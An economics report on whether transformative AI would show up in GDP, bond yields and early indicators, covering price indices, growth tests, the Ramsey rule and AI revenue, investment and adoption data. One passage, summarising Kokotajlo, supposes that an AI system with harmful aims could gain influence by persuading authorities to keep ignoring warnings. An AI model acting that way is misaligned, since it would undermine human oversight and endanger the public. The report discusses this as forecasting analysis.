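Korinek and colleagues calculated median growth of 5.3 per cent from what Americans expect of AI, whereas members of the public who forecast GDP directly in the earlier survey gave 2.4 per cent. The figures differ partly because the model uses an optimistic assumption about investment, and partly because the higher figure is for a single year at the end of the decade while the lower one is a five-year average. But people who expect AI to do much of the work in an economy do not seem to raise their growth forecasts to match. Economists may do the same, which could partly explain their low forecasts.

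## Would GDP show the change, and how soon?

A forecast of GDP growth predicts what statisticians will record. They add up spending on final goods and services and use price indices to remove inflation. AI could make the result misleading, because it makes some services almost free and improves others faster than price indices can account for. But the known measurement errors look too small to hide a rise in growth from 2 to 10 per cent for long. A bigger problem with GDP as a signal is that it comes late.

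### Services that become cheap or free

Suppose people in a country buy 500 million pages of translation a year at $20 a page, which adds $10 billion to GDP. AI then cuts the price to 50 cents, and they buy 5 billion pages. They now use ten times as much translation, but its contribution to nominal GDP, which uses current prices, falls by three-quarters to $2.5 billion. Its measured real output, which is adjusted for price changes, depends on how much of the price fall statisticians detect.

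| Price fall that the index records | Real output of translation, at the old price | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|
| 97.5% (all of it) | $100 billion | Ten times as much |
| 50% | $5 billion | Half as much |
| None | $2.5 billion | A quarter as much |

Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth of all products, weighted by their shares of spending. Once translation's share has fallen by three-quarters, doubling its output adds only a quarter as much to growth as before, even with a perfect index.

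A service that becomes free drops out of GDP. Similarly, Trammell (2026) notes in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that a restaurant meal counts towards GDP, but the work of cooking the same meal at home (home production) does not. Someone who prepares a tax return with a free chatbot instead of paying an accountant therefore lowers GDP until the accountant finds other work.

Economists can estimate the missing value by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up a product. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* describes three such surveys of Americans, each with 1,500 or 2,000 respondents. The surveys measure consumer surplus, the value of a product to its users beyond what they pay. GDP has never included consumer surplus, even for electric light, so omitting it for AI biases a comparison with past growth only if AI's surplus is unusually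 large.

The problem is also smaller when firms are the users. If AI lowers an insurer's costs, the saving can reach GDP through cheaper or more plentiful insurance, even if nobody has priced the AI correctly. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, find that greater use of AI is correlated with lower prices to purchasers, partly because of lower labour and materials costs, but this does not show that AI caused the lower prices.

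### How far wrong are the price indices?

A matched-model index follows the price of each product from month to month. If a new AI model is much better than its predecessor but costs the same, the index does not change. A hedonic index uses an estimate of how price varies with quality to calculate the price change at constant quality.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) calculates matched-model and hedonic price indexes for AI models that developers sell for text and code. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the matched-model index fell by about 7 per cent a year and the hedonic index by about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 10 to 59 per cent for the hedonic figure. The hedonic index did not fall in the first half of 2026, and the data do not establish any fall in the price of a completed task.

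US consumer price statistics use matched models for software, without hedonic adjustment. *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns* (Hoenig, 2026) reports that the official price of computer software and accessories rose by a record 17 per cent in the year to June 2026. A Federal Reserve note, *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026), warns that changes in how companies charge for software, and the lack of explicit quality adjustment, may distort this category.

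These errors affect measured growth in proportion to AI services' share of final spending. If that share were 1 per cent, the gap between Zhu's two indices would leave about 0.4 percentage points of growth a year unmeasured. For 8 points to go unmeasured, the share would have to be about 18 per cent.

Other quality adjustments give far larger numbers. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI economy*, estimate that quality-adjusted "AI GDP" grew by more than 2,500 per cent in both 2024 and 2025, because of more data centres, more efficient chips and better algorithms. But 26 times as much effective computation is not necessarily worth 26 times as much to its users. Trammell illustrates this with an ocean that turns into orange juice. Output valued at the old price of juice would rise enormously, although the economy would hardly have changed.

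### New products can lower measured growth

Trammell thinks a deeper problem with GDP would remain even if statisticians measured every price correctly. He imagines an economy that produces only food, and 5 per cent more of it each year. Someone then invents string quartets, whose output grows by 1 per cent a year. People already have plenty of food, so they spend a growing share of their income on music, and GDP growth falls from 5 per cent towards 1 per cent. Everyone has as much food as before and music as well, but measured growth is lower than if nobody had invented string quartets.

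AI might invent new products so quickly that the same thing happened repeatedly. Trammell concludes that GDP growth could stay ordinary, or even slow down, while robots transformed the economy, but he doesn't consider this the most likely outcome. He gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human company, permanently limits growth before it has risen more than tenfold. Overall, he gives about a one in two chance that growth peaks at more than ten times its present rate. On his estimates, growth of 10 per cent should therefore be more likely than not, though he gives no date.

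### The productivity J-curve

Firms also have to invest in reorganisation, and national accounts leave out much of this investment. For example, an insurer's 100 employees might produce $10 million of services a year. If it assigns ten of them to redesign its claims process around AI, output falls to $9 million. The new process is a valuable asset, but statisticians do not record it, so measured productivity drops by 10 per cent. When the process later raises output, measured productivity grows faster than actual productivity because the accounts omit the asset responsible.

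*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) estimates that, after accounting for unrecorded investment related to computer hardware and software, US total factor productivity was 15.9 per cent higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed. Even if that whole gap had built up in 20 years, it would have added only 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

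AI may require more reorganisation than computers did, and so more unrecorded investment. But a constant amount of unrecorded investment would not hide any growth in output, since it would be missing from both years compared. To hide 8 percentage points of growth, unrecorded investment would have to increase by about 8 per cent of GDP every year and would equal about a quarter of GDP after three years, which is hard to believe.

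Statisticians are starting to count some of these assets. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the 2025 international standard for national accounts, which counts as an asset the data that firms collect and use in production. The paper also cites a Bureau of Economic Analysis estimate that this change raises the contribution of information technology capital to US growth between 2002 and 2024 by about a third. Anyone comparing growth before and after such a change needs figures that use the same definition.

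### How many years would rule out chance?

The Bureau of Economic Analysis usually publishes its first estimate of a quarter's growth about a month after the quarter ends. Two updates follow in the next two months, and annual revisions continue for years. Early figures can mislead even experts. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* describes an article from early 2026 in which Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-founded an AI consulting firm, argued that AI was measurably raising productivity. He cited fourth-quarter growth of 3.7 per cent at a time when statisticians had cut their estimate of new jobs by about 403,000. The Bureau's first estimate for that quarter was about 1.4 per cent, and its later estimates were lower.

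Yearly figures are steadier, but they still vary. Since 2000, US growth has averaged about 2 per cent, with a standard deviation of a little under 2 percentage points. Suppose the true trend is still 2 per cent, the standard deviation is 2 points, and each year is independent of the last. The average over *n* years then has a standard deviation of 2 ÷ √*n*, so an average growth rate *g* lies

(*g* − 2) × √*n* ÷ 2

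standard deviations above the trend. A result 1.96 standard deviations above it would happen by chance once in 40 times, and one 3.09 above it once in 1,000 times.

| Average growth | Years until chance is below 1 in 40 | Years until chance is below 1 in 1,000 | The stricter test, if two years hold only as much information as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 6% | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 2 |

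The last column allows for the tendency of good years to cluster, as they did in the late 1990s. The US economy grew by more than 4 per cent in each year from 1997 to 2000, enough to pass the weaker test, but by only about 1 per cent in 2001. Growth of 4 per cent could therefore continue for a decade or more before anyone could be sure that the trend had changed.

A single year of 10 per cent growth would be enough to rule out ordinary variation, assuming no exceptional event such as a war or a pandemic, but it would not identify the cause.

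### Could the decisive events come first?

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects to using GDP at all to date transformative AI. He argues that the date that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but the two might need different capabilities and take different amounts of time to follow, so growth might not come first.

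He gives several reasons why faster economic growth might come second. Speeding up the whole economy means designing products, building factories and making AI cheaper than the workers it replaces, whereas gaining political influence might take only one very capable system, even if it cost $1 million a day to run. Rival governments might also keep their best AI secret instead of selling it. An AI system with harmful aims might only need to persuade the authorities to keep ignoring the people who warned about it, which could be much quicker than transforming industry.

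As a historical comparison, Kokotajlo notes that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, although world growth had barely begun to accelerate. When a reader objected that population growth was already speeding up by then, Kokotajlo agreed that GDP in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world GDP, but thought most of his argument still held. He claims only that the point of no return could easily come first.

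Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects more warning from growth figures. He predicts a slow "takeoff", where takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having little influence to having an overwhelming one. AI Impacts records that he calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and over eight years before it first doubles in two. Doubling in eight years requires average growth of 9 per cent a year, and doubling in four requires 19 per cent. If Christiano is right, the world would spend years growing at close to Nadella's benchmark before growth became much faster.

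Christiano reasons that slightly less powerful AI will come before extremely powerful AI, and that the earlier systems will already be valuable enough to speed up growth. According to Kokotajlo, the two discussed the post and Christiano was not persuaded. He replied that companies would develop AI products far faster than past products, so the AI products could raise growth in the months or years before much better versions appeared.

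Critics of Christiano's definition point out that steady progress in AI can look sudden in GDP. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a small AI-driven part and a large remainder. If the AI-driven part starts at 1 per cent of output and doubles every year while the rest grows by 2 per cent, total annual growth over the first five years is 3, 4, 6, 9 and 15 per cent. AI progresses at the same pace throughout, but growth passes 10 per cent only in the fifth year. Regulation could delay the signal further. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* suggests that governments might keep very capable AI out of industries such as housing and medicine.

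The disagreement depends on whether firms can put one generation of AI to use before developers produce a much better one. If adoption takes five years and large improvements take only one year, Kokotajlo's order of events is more plausible. Faster progress in AI therefore makes GDP less useful as a warning, though GDP could still confirm afterwards that the economy had changed.

### False alarms

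Several economies have grown by 10 per cent or more for reasons unrelated to any new technology. Ireland initially reported growth of 26 per cent for 2015, after a few multinational companies moved intellectual property and other assets to their Irish subsidiaries. Income from goods made elsewhere then counted as Irish output. Ireland's statistics office now also publishes a modified measure of national income that removes much of the distortion.

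Guyana began producing offshore oil at the end of 2019, and its economy grew by more than 60 per cent in 2022. The country has fewer than a million people, so one industry could multiply its output. Growth figures can also mislead during a rebound. British output fell by about 10 per cent in 2020 and rose by almost 9 per cent in 2021, but remained below its 2019 level. In the United States, growth reached an annual rate of about 35 per cent in the third quarter of 2020 as businesses reopened.

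AI investment could itself cause a false alarm, because building a data centre adds to GDP straight away, whether or not anyone later finds a profitable use for it. O'Trakoun (2026), in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*, cites a St. Louis Fed study which found that AI-related investment added 0.97 percentage points to US growth in the first three quarters of 2025. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) cautions that the effect on growth is smaller than headline investment figures suggest, because the United States imports much of the hardware.

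Investment adds to GDP growth only in years when investment rises. For data centres alone to lift US growth from 2 to 10 per cent, investment in domestically produced buildings and equipment would have to rise by about $2.5 trillion in one year, and by at least as much again the next year to keep growth there. A construction boom is therefore unlikely to produce several years of 10 per cent growth, though it could easily produce a misleading year of 4 per cent.

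### A test for 10 per cent growth

Growth of 10 per cent would be convincing evidence of transformative AI if it met these conditions:

1. **Economies.** It occurs in the United States and at least one other large, rich economy. Output in each is above its previous peak, and national income rises along with GDP. This excludes oil booms in small countries, recoveries, and profits that companies have merely moved across borders.
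2. **Duration.** Growth averages at least 10 per cent over three calendar years. Two years would be enough to rule out chance, and the third allows time for revisions and for an investment boom to falter.
3. **Productivity.** TFP grows by at least 4 per cent a year, about four times its usual rate, after adjustment for how intensively firms use their equipment. The adjustment matters because TFP also jumps when idle factories reopen.

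The TFP threshold comes from growth accounting. If capital grows as fast as output, 10 per cent output growth requires TFP growth of between 3.9 and 5.8 per cent. If TFP growth stayed at 1 per cent, capital would have to grow by roughly 15 to 22 per cent a year. That could reflect either a construction boom or firms successfully building AI workers, which statisticians would count as capital. To tell the two apart, one could check whether output other than data centres and AI equipment was also growing by about 10 per cent.

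Failing the test would be much weaker evidence against transformative AI than passing would be for it, since free services and new products can hold measured growth down. If American growth first reached 10 per cent in 2029, the third year of GDP figures needed to pass the test would not appear until early 2032.

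## Do interest rates show that investors expect it?

Investors who expect 10 per cent growth have reason to act before it arrives, so bond prices could give earlier evidence than GDP. In late 2026 US government bonds paid nearly 3 per cent a year above inflation, the most in over 20 years. The rate would be far higher if investors were confident of 10 per cent growth soon, but it is compatible with them seeing a modest chance of it.

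### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that long-term real rates should rise well before transformative AI arrives. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If many people think this way, borrowers must offer lenders higher rates. People who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save, so that belief should raise rates too.

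Comparing the value of a dollar spent now with that of a dollar lent for a year gives a rule for the size of the effect. Suppose that an extra dollar is worth *C*^(−γ) to someone who already consumes *C*, where γ measures how fast extra consumption loses value. If a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when γ is 1, and a quarter as much when γ is 2. People are also impatient, so they discount next year's consumption at a rate ρ.

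Lending a dollar at a real rate *r* costs *C*^(−γ) today. It brings back 1 + *r* dollars, each worth *C*^(−γ) × (1 + *g*)^(−γ) ÷ (1 + ρ), where *g* is the growth of the lender's consumption. People adjust their saving until the cost and the benefit are equal, which requires

1 + *r* = (1 + ρ) × (1 + *g*)^γ

For small rates this is approximately

real rate = impatience + γ × consumption growth

Economists call this the Ramsey rule. With impatience of 1 per cent and growth of 2 per cent, the real rate is 3 per cent if γ is 1 and 5 per cent if γ is 2. Growth of 10 per cent raises it to 11 or 21 per cent respectively. A 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction adds about one percentage point to the rate, because it works like extra impatience.

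### How much would show in a 30-year bond?

Those figures apply if everyone is certain of fast growth and it starts at once. But a 30-year bond yield averages over three decades and over everything investors think might happen. The table applies the same rule, with γ at 1, to a bond that makes a single payment after 30 years. It shows how many percentage points the real yield would rise if growth increased from 2 to 10 per cent and stayed there.

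| When 10 per cent growth begins | Investors are certain | 50% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 8.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| In 10 years | 5.3 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| In 20 years | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

A 10 per cent chance of fast growth raises the 30-year yield by much less than a tenth of what certain fast growth would. The bond's payment is worth most to its owner if fast growth never comes, so that possibility largely determines the bond's price. A chance *p* of fast growth can raise the yield by at most −ln(1 − *p*) ÷ 30, however fast the growth and however high γ. For a 10 per cent chance, that limit is 0.35 percentage points. The same limit applies to a 10 per cent chance of extinction within 30 years.

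Real yields can count against a confident forecast of fast growth, but they cannot show whether investors give it a small probability. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin likewise says that growth above 10 per cent would certainly push rates up a lot, but that an expectation of 5 per cent growth would be hard to detect.

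### Growth and real rates across countries

Earlier research found only a weak or even negative relation between growth and real rates. Chow and colleagues think poor measurement is partly to blame, because most of that research estimated expected inflation from past inflation. They use bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, which have yields that are already real rates, and compare those yields with professional forecasters' expectations of growth over ten years. For a larger sample, they take ordinary bond yields and subtract forecasters' expected inflation. Their survey data cover 89 countries.

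When expected growth was one percentage point higher, the real yield on inflation-linked bonds was 0.60 to 0.65 points higher, but in a larger sample the difference was only 0.19 points. Chow and colleagues have more confidence in comparisons of changes over time, which give an average of about 0.5 points. Expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in those changes, so other influences on real rates were much stronger.

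An effect of 0.5 corresponds to a γ of about 0.5. If expected growth rose from 2 to 10 per cent, real rates would then rise by about 4 percentage points, instead of the 8 or 16 in the textbook examples. That would still be easy to see, but no country in the data had an expected acceleration nearly that large. The evidence is also mostly correlational. A test based on news about patents could show cause and effect, but the 2023 paper describes it as still in progress.

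### Bond yields when AI companies release models

A more direct test is whether bond yields move when investors learn something about AI. In the July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured yields on ordinary US Treasury bonds and on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after.

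Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and the decline lasted about six weeks after the model's release. Much of the decline came in the two or three weeks before it, possibly because outside experts often try a model early.

Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years to check whether chance could explain this. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found a probability of about 4 per cent that random dates would produce a change as large as the one within 15 trading days of a release. For the 30-day window, the probability was 13 per cent, which is not strong evidence.

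The result is clearer when the releases are grouped by how the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier, yields fell significantly, with corrected p-values of 0.007 for the shorter window and 0.04 for the longer one. Around the other 13, where the forecast moved later, yields did not change significantly.

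One weakness is that 16 of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so their windows overlap heavily. The method separates the overlapping releases by assuming every release has the same kind of effect. Removing two or three well-chosen dates can make the result statistically insignificant, although yields still fall. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren's follow-up to an earlier version of the study, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones, which anyone can download.

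Under the Ramsey rule, falling yields mean that investors expect slower consumption growth or a lower risk of extinction. With γ at 2, the average release would have lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Alternatively, it would have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases the first figure adds up to 1.47 points, most of the growth that a rich country normally has. It is hard to believe that investors became so pessimistic, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves look for other explanations:

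- **Unequal gains.** AI may enrich people who own shares while the people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer and save more.
- **More saving by the rich.** Wealthy households save a large part of any gain, and some of that money goes into bonds.
- **Safer government debt.** Faster growth would bring in more tax, so lenders would worry less about US public finances. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with Hanno Lustig, favour this explanation. But the price of insurance against a US government default hardly moved around the releases.

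In the first two cases, yields could fall even if investors expected faster growth for the economy as a whole. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that bond investors respond to AI news, but it does not show what they expect AI to do.

### Could investors expect fast growth while rates stay low?

The first of those explanations is the most serious objection to the Ramsey argument. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca, in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets rises from 6 to more than 20 per cent.

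Chow and colleagues had considered economies in which people face different income risks. In the standard versions, those risks lower the real rate, but faster growth still raises it. They accept that the rate could fall if growth made some people richer and others poorer, as it does in Anthropic's extreme scenario. Whether it would fall in that scenario depends on who buys the bonds. The theory is unsettled, even within Maresca's own work. In the earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people compete to own wealth before AI arrives, which pushes interest rates up.

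Safe bonds might also become more attractive because AI makes the future less certain. In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, PIMCO, a large bond investor, expects this effect to hold real rates down in the near to medium term. In the Ramsey rule, uncertainty subtracts ½ × γ² × the variance of growth from the real rate. If γ is 2, an increase in expected growth from 2 to 10 per cent adds 16 points to the real rate. To cancel that, growth would need a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points, compared with roughly 2 in recent US history. Uncertainty could easily offset the effect of a small rise in expected growth, but it is unlikely to offset that of a confident forecast of 10 per cent.

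New products could also weaken the link. If AI keeps inventing things that people want, an extra dollar may stay valuable to them even when they are rich, so they would have no reason to save less.

The people who expect transformative AI may have too little money to move the market. Halperin says that believers in San Francisco are committing tens of billions of dollars, whereas investors hold about $32 trillion of tradable US government debt. The usual reply, that a few well-informed traders can correct a price by betting against everyone else, is weaker here. A trader who bets on higher long-term rates may lose money for years before others agree, and nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

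Finally, bond prices are good evidence of what investors believe, but investors may be wrong. When Chow and colleagues first published their argument in January 2023, real rates were low, and they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating it. Bond investors have made large mistakes recently. Richter (2026), in *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*, describes a 30-year bond that the US Treasury sold in August 2020 at a yield of 1.4 per cent. Its buyers did not foresee the surge in inflation over the next two years, and by July 2026 the bond was worth about 48 cents on the dollar.

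### Why returns barely rise in the Anthropic model

Growth of 15 per cent should put the real rate at about 16 per cent if γ is 1. Yet in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the net return on capital rises only from 6.5 to 8.3 per cent, because their model has no savers who decide how much to consume. It instead assumes that the capital stock rises by about 3 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in what capital earns. Before depreciation of 5 per cent, those earnings rise from 11.5 to 13.3 per cent of the capital's value. That increase of about 16 per cent is enough to produce the scenario's much larger capital stock.

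The small rise in returns therefore results from assuming that capital is easy to obtain. If savers behaved as the Ramsey rule implies, they would demand much higher returns to finance the boom, and the economy would have less capital and slower growth.

A short boom would also have little effect on very long bonds. If investors were certain of the extreme scenario's 32 per cent gain in output by 2030, and consumption rose as much as output and stayed at that higher level, then with γ at 1 the 30-year real yield would rise by only about 0.9 points and the ten-year yield by 2.8 points. The ten-year yield is therefore the better test of whether investors expect a boom before 2030.

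### Real yields in late 2026

On 19 November 2026 the US Treasury sold ten-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.903 per cent, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026), a German market report. That was up from 2.438 per cent in July and the highest at any ten-year TIPS auction since July 2002. The 30-year real yield had reached 2.91 per cent in mid-July 2026, compared with −0.6 per cent at the end of 2021.

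These yields are close to the 3 per cent that the Ramsey rule gives for ordinary growth when γ is 1, so ordinary growth can explain them without any expectation of an AI boom. The increase is harder to interpret. Yields rose by half a point in four months, while a newly perceived 10 per cent chance of Anthropic's extreme scenario would add about 0.25 points to the ten-year yield. But other causes could easily account for the whole rise.

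War with Iran drove up energy prices from late February, and investors began to expect the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. Towfighi (2026), in *30-year US Treasury yield hits highest level in 19 years*, also reports worries about government deficits and defence spending. In Canada, Germany, France and several other countries, 30-year yields reached a 12-month high on the same day in May, according to The Straits Times' *A US inflation fear indicator just hit its highest* (2026).

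Fear of inflation alone does not explain the rise in yields well. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the rise in ten-year yields between late February and September was in real yields, and TIPS already protect their owners against inflation. At the November auction, the gap between ordinary and inflation-linked yields implied average inflation of only 2.15 per cent over the next ten years. Heavy government borrowing and expectations that the Federal Reserve will keep rates high are more plausible explanations, because both can raise real yields directly. Richter adds that the Federal Reserve had held TIPS yields down during the pandemic by buying large amounts of TIPS, and that yields rose once it stopped.

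AI investment probably raises interest rates as well. Halperin cites a Meta bond of about $27 billion as an example of the borrowing that pays for data centres. Such borrowing raises rates whether or not the data centres turn out to be useful, so the increase reflects technology companies' expectations more than those of bond investors.

### What share prices can add

Share prices are harder to interpret because faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them. If a company's payouts grow at the same rate *g* as consumption, and investors ignore risk, its shares are worth

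yearly payout ÷ (*r* − *g*) = yearly payout ÷ (ρ + (γ − 1) × *g*)

Share prices rise with expected growth only if γ is below 1. If γ is 1, growth has no effect on the price. If γ is 2 and impatience is 1 per cent, raising expected growth from 2 to 10 per cent cuts the price from 33 to 9 times the yearly payout.

Chow and colleagues give further reasons for caution about share prices. Extinction would make shares worthless, a government might seize the profits, and the company that develops transformative AI might not be listed on a stock exchange. Neither the S&P 500 index of large US companies nor shares in the chip maker Nvidia moved unusually around the model releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied, apart from brief periods well before a release.

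Share prices are more useful for showing which companies investors expect to profit. A high Nvidia share price implies that investors expect large sales of AI chips, but Nvidia could achieve those sales in an economy that grows by 3 per cent. By May 2026 US shares had recovered their losses from the start of the Iran war and reached record highs, while bond prices had not recovered. Investors who expected much faster growth might produce that combination, but so might investors who expected high AI profits and worried about government debt.

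## Which other indicators would move first, and what do they show now?

Interest rates depend on what investors expect, but other economic data measure what firms and workers are already doing. Before AI could transform the economy, companies would have to build data centres and sell AI services, so investment and AI revenue should rise first. More firms would then use AI for more of their work. Hiring and pay would change in the jobs that AI can do, productivity growth would rise and labour's share of income would fall. These changes would all come before GDP growth approached 10 per cent. In early December 2026, AI revenue and investment are growing very fast. The later indicators have moved by amounts that ordinary causes could explain.

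### AI companies' revenue

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which cites an unnamed person with knowledge of the figures. Anthropic reported about $17 billion for the same quarter. According to a Russian news report, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic's revenue includes sales made through cloud companies, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

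AI companies often quote a run rate, which is what a year's revenue would be if the latest pace continued. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year. Together they come to $118 billion, or about 0.4 per cent of US GDP, which is roughly $32 trillion. These run rates are unaudited. The two companies' direct contribution to US GDP is smaller, because the run rates include sales to foreign customers and part of the money pays for imported chips.

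By comparison, growth of 10 per cent would mean about $3 trillion of extra output each year. AI revenue could rise by much less than that, because customers should gain more from AI than they pay for it. Raising growth from 2 to 10 per cent requires about $2.6 trillion of additional output in a year. If customers gain five times what they pay, and all of that gain appears in GDP, the whole AI industry's revenue would have to grow by about $500 billion in that year. A rise of that size would be a strong early sign of a transition.

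Anthropic's revenue rose by 47 per cent between the second and third quarters, and OpenAI's by nearly 50 per cent. If both kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter, their combined annualised revenue would rise by roughly $400 billion within a year. But growth seems to be slowing. Anthropic's revenue had grown by more than 140 per cent in the previous quarter, and OpenAI's run rate was the same at the end of November as two months earlier. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below its projections.

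The companies' losses are another reason for caution. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on its operations in the third quarter, more than its revenue, while Anthropic lost $567 million. Investors are therefore paying for part of the expansion, and they could stop before customers gain enough from AI to fund the expansion themselves.

### Investment, before and after imports

The United States is in an investment boom. Spending on business equipment grew at an annual rate of 21.8 per cent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). In the government's first estimate, which Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) covers, investment in information processing equipment, which includes the servers in data centres, grew at a rate of 37.4 per cent. Investment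 in software grew at 9.6 per cent, and in research and development at 7.5 per cent.

This spending adds much less to GDP growth than these rates suggest. If a company spends $10 million on imported servers and $3 million on installing them, investment rises by $13 million. Statisticians then subtract the $10 million of imports, because the servers were made abroad, so GDP rises by $3 million.

A category's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate. If information processing equipment makes up 2.5 per cent of US GDP, growth of 37.4 per cent adds about 0.9 percentage points before imports are subtracted. If three-quarters of the additional equipment were imported, the contribution would fall to about 0.2 points. Both shares are illustrative assumptions, and not all of this equipment is for AI.

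Imports can subtract a lot from GDP growth. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, purchases by American consumers and businesses, including imports, grew at a rate of 5.8 per cent, while GDP grew at 4.3 per cent. Khaleej Times reports that imports subtracted 2.58 percentage points from GDP growth, but that figure covers all imports, not just AI equipment.

Because of the subtraction, a fall in AI investment would also reduce GDP by less than the fall itself. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, made this point to Khaleej Times after technology shares fell sharply in November. He thought the drop in share prices would hardly affect investment in the fourth quarter but might begin to slow it later in 2027, as companies found it harder to raise money.

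The key indicator of a transition is a rapid rise in investment's share of the economy. Business investment is about a seventh of US GDP. In the first estimate, it grew at 12.7 per cent while GDP grew at 3.4 per cent, which would raise its share by a little over one percentage point a year. Anthropic's extreme scenario requires total investment to rise from about a quarter of output to an average of about 70 per cent over four years. Even a version that needed much less capital would require the share to rise by several percentage points a year.

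### Use by firms

Buying AI does not raise output until firms use it. The main official evidence on whether they do is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. It asks whether a business has used AI in the past two weeks.

The share of firms using AI was between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It had reached 21.7 per cent by July, up from 17.7 per cent in January, according to an analysis of the survey cited in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME’s 2026 Best Colleges Ranking* (2026). Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to early October and found that AI use was 40.7 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees, up from around 30 per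 cent in February, and between 21 and 24 per cent among firms with fewer than 50.

Older figures are not comparable with these. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and it now asks whether the firm uses AI in any business function. Figures in a Federal Reserve note (2026) imply that the rate under the old wording had reached about 10 per cent, while the new wording gave about 18 per cent by the end of 2025. The change in wording therefore seems to have raised the reported rate by more than a year of actual growth did. The Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026, when an executive order required it to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Willison notes that the form explains the new term, so the effect may be small.

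Firms have predicted their own AI adoption fairly well. The Federal Reserve note reports that at the start of 2025 about 9 per cent of firms planned to be using AI within six months, and use in June was in line with that. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a special AI supplement to the survey, found that in the winter of 2025–26 firms expected adoption to reach 22 per cent within six months, and the July figure was close to that. Firms correctly expected no sudden jump in either period.

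The share of firms that use AI is a poor guide to how much work AI does. A bakery that writes one advertisement with a chatbot counts the same as an insurer that processes most of its claims with AI. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the winter figure from 18 to 32 per cent, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, because large firms are more likely to use AI. But 57 per cent of the firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions that the supplement covers. In early May, the share of firms using AI was 39.7 per cent in the information sector and 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance, but around 14 per cent in retail, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* (2026).

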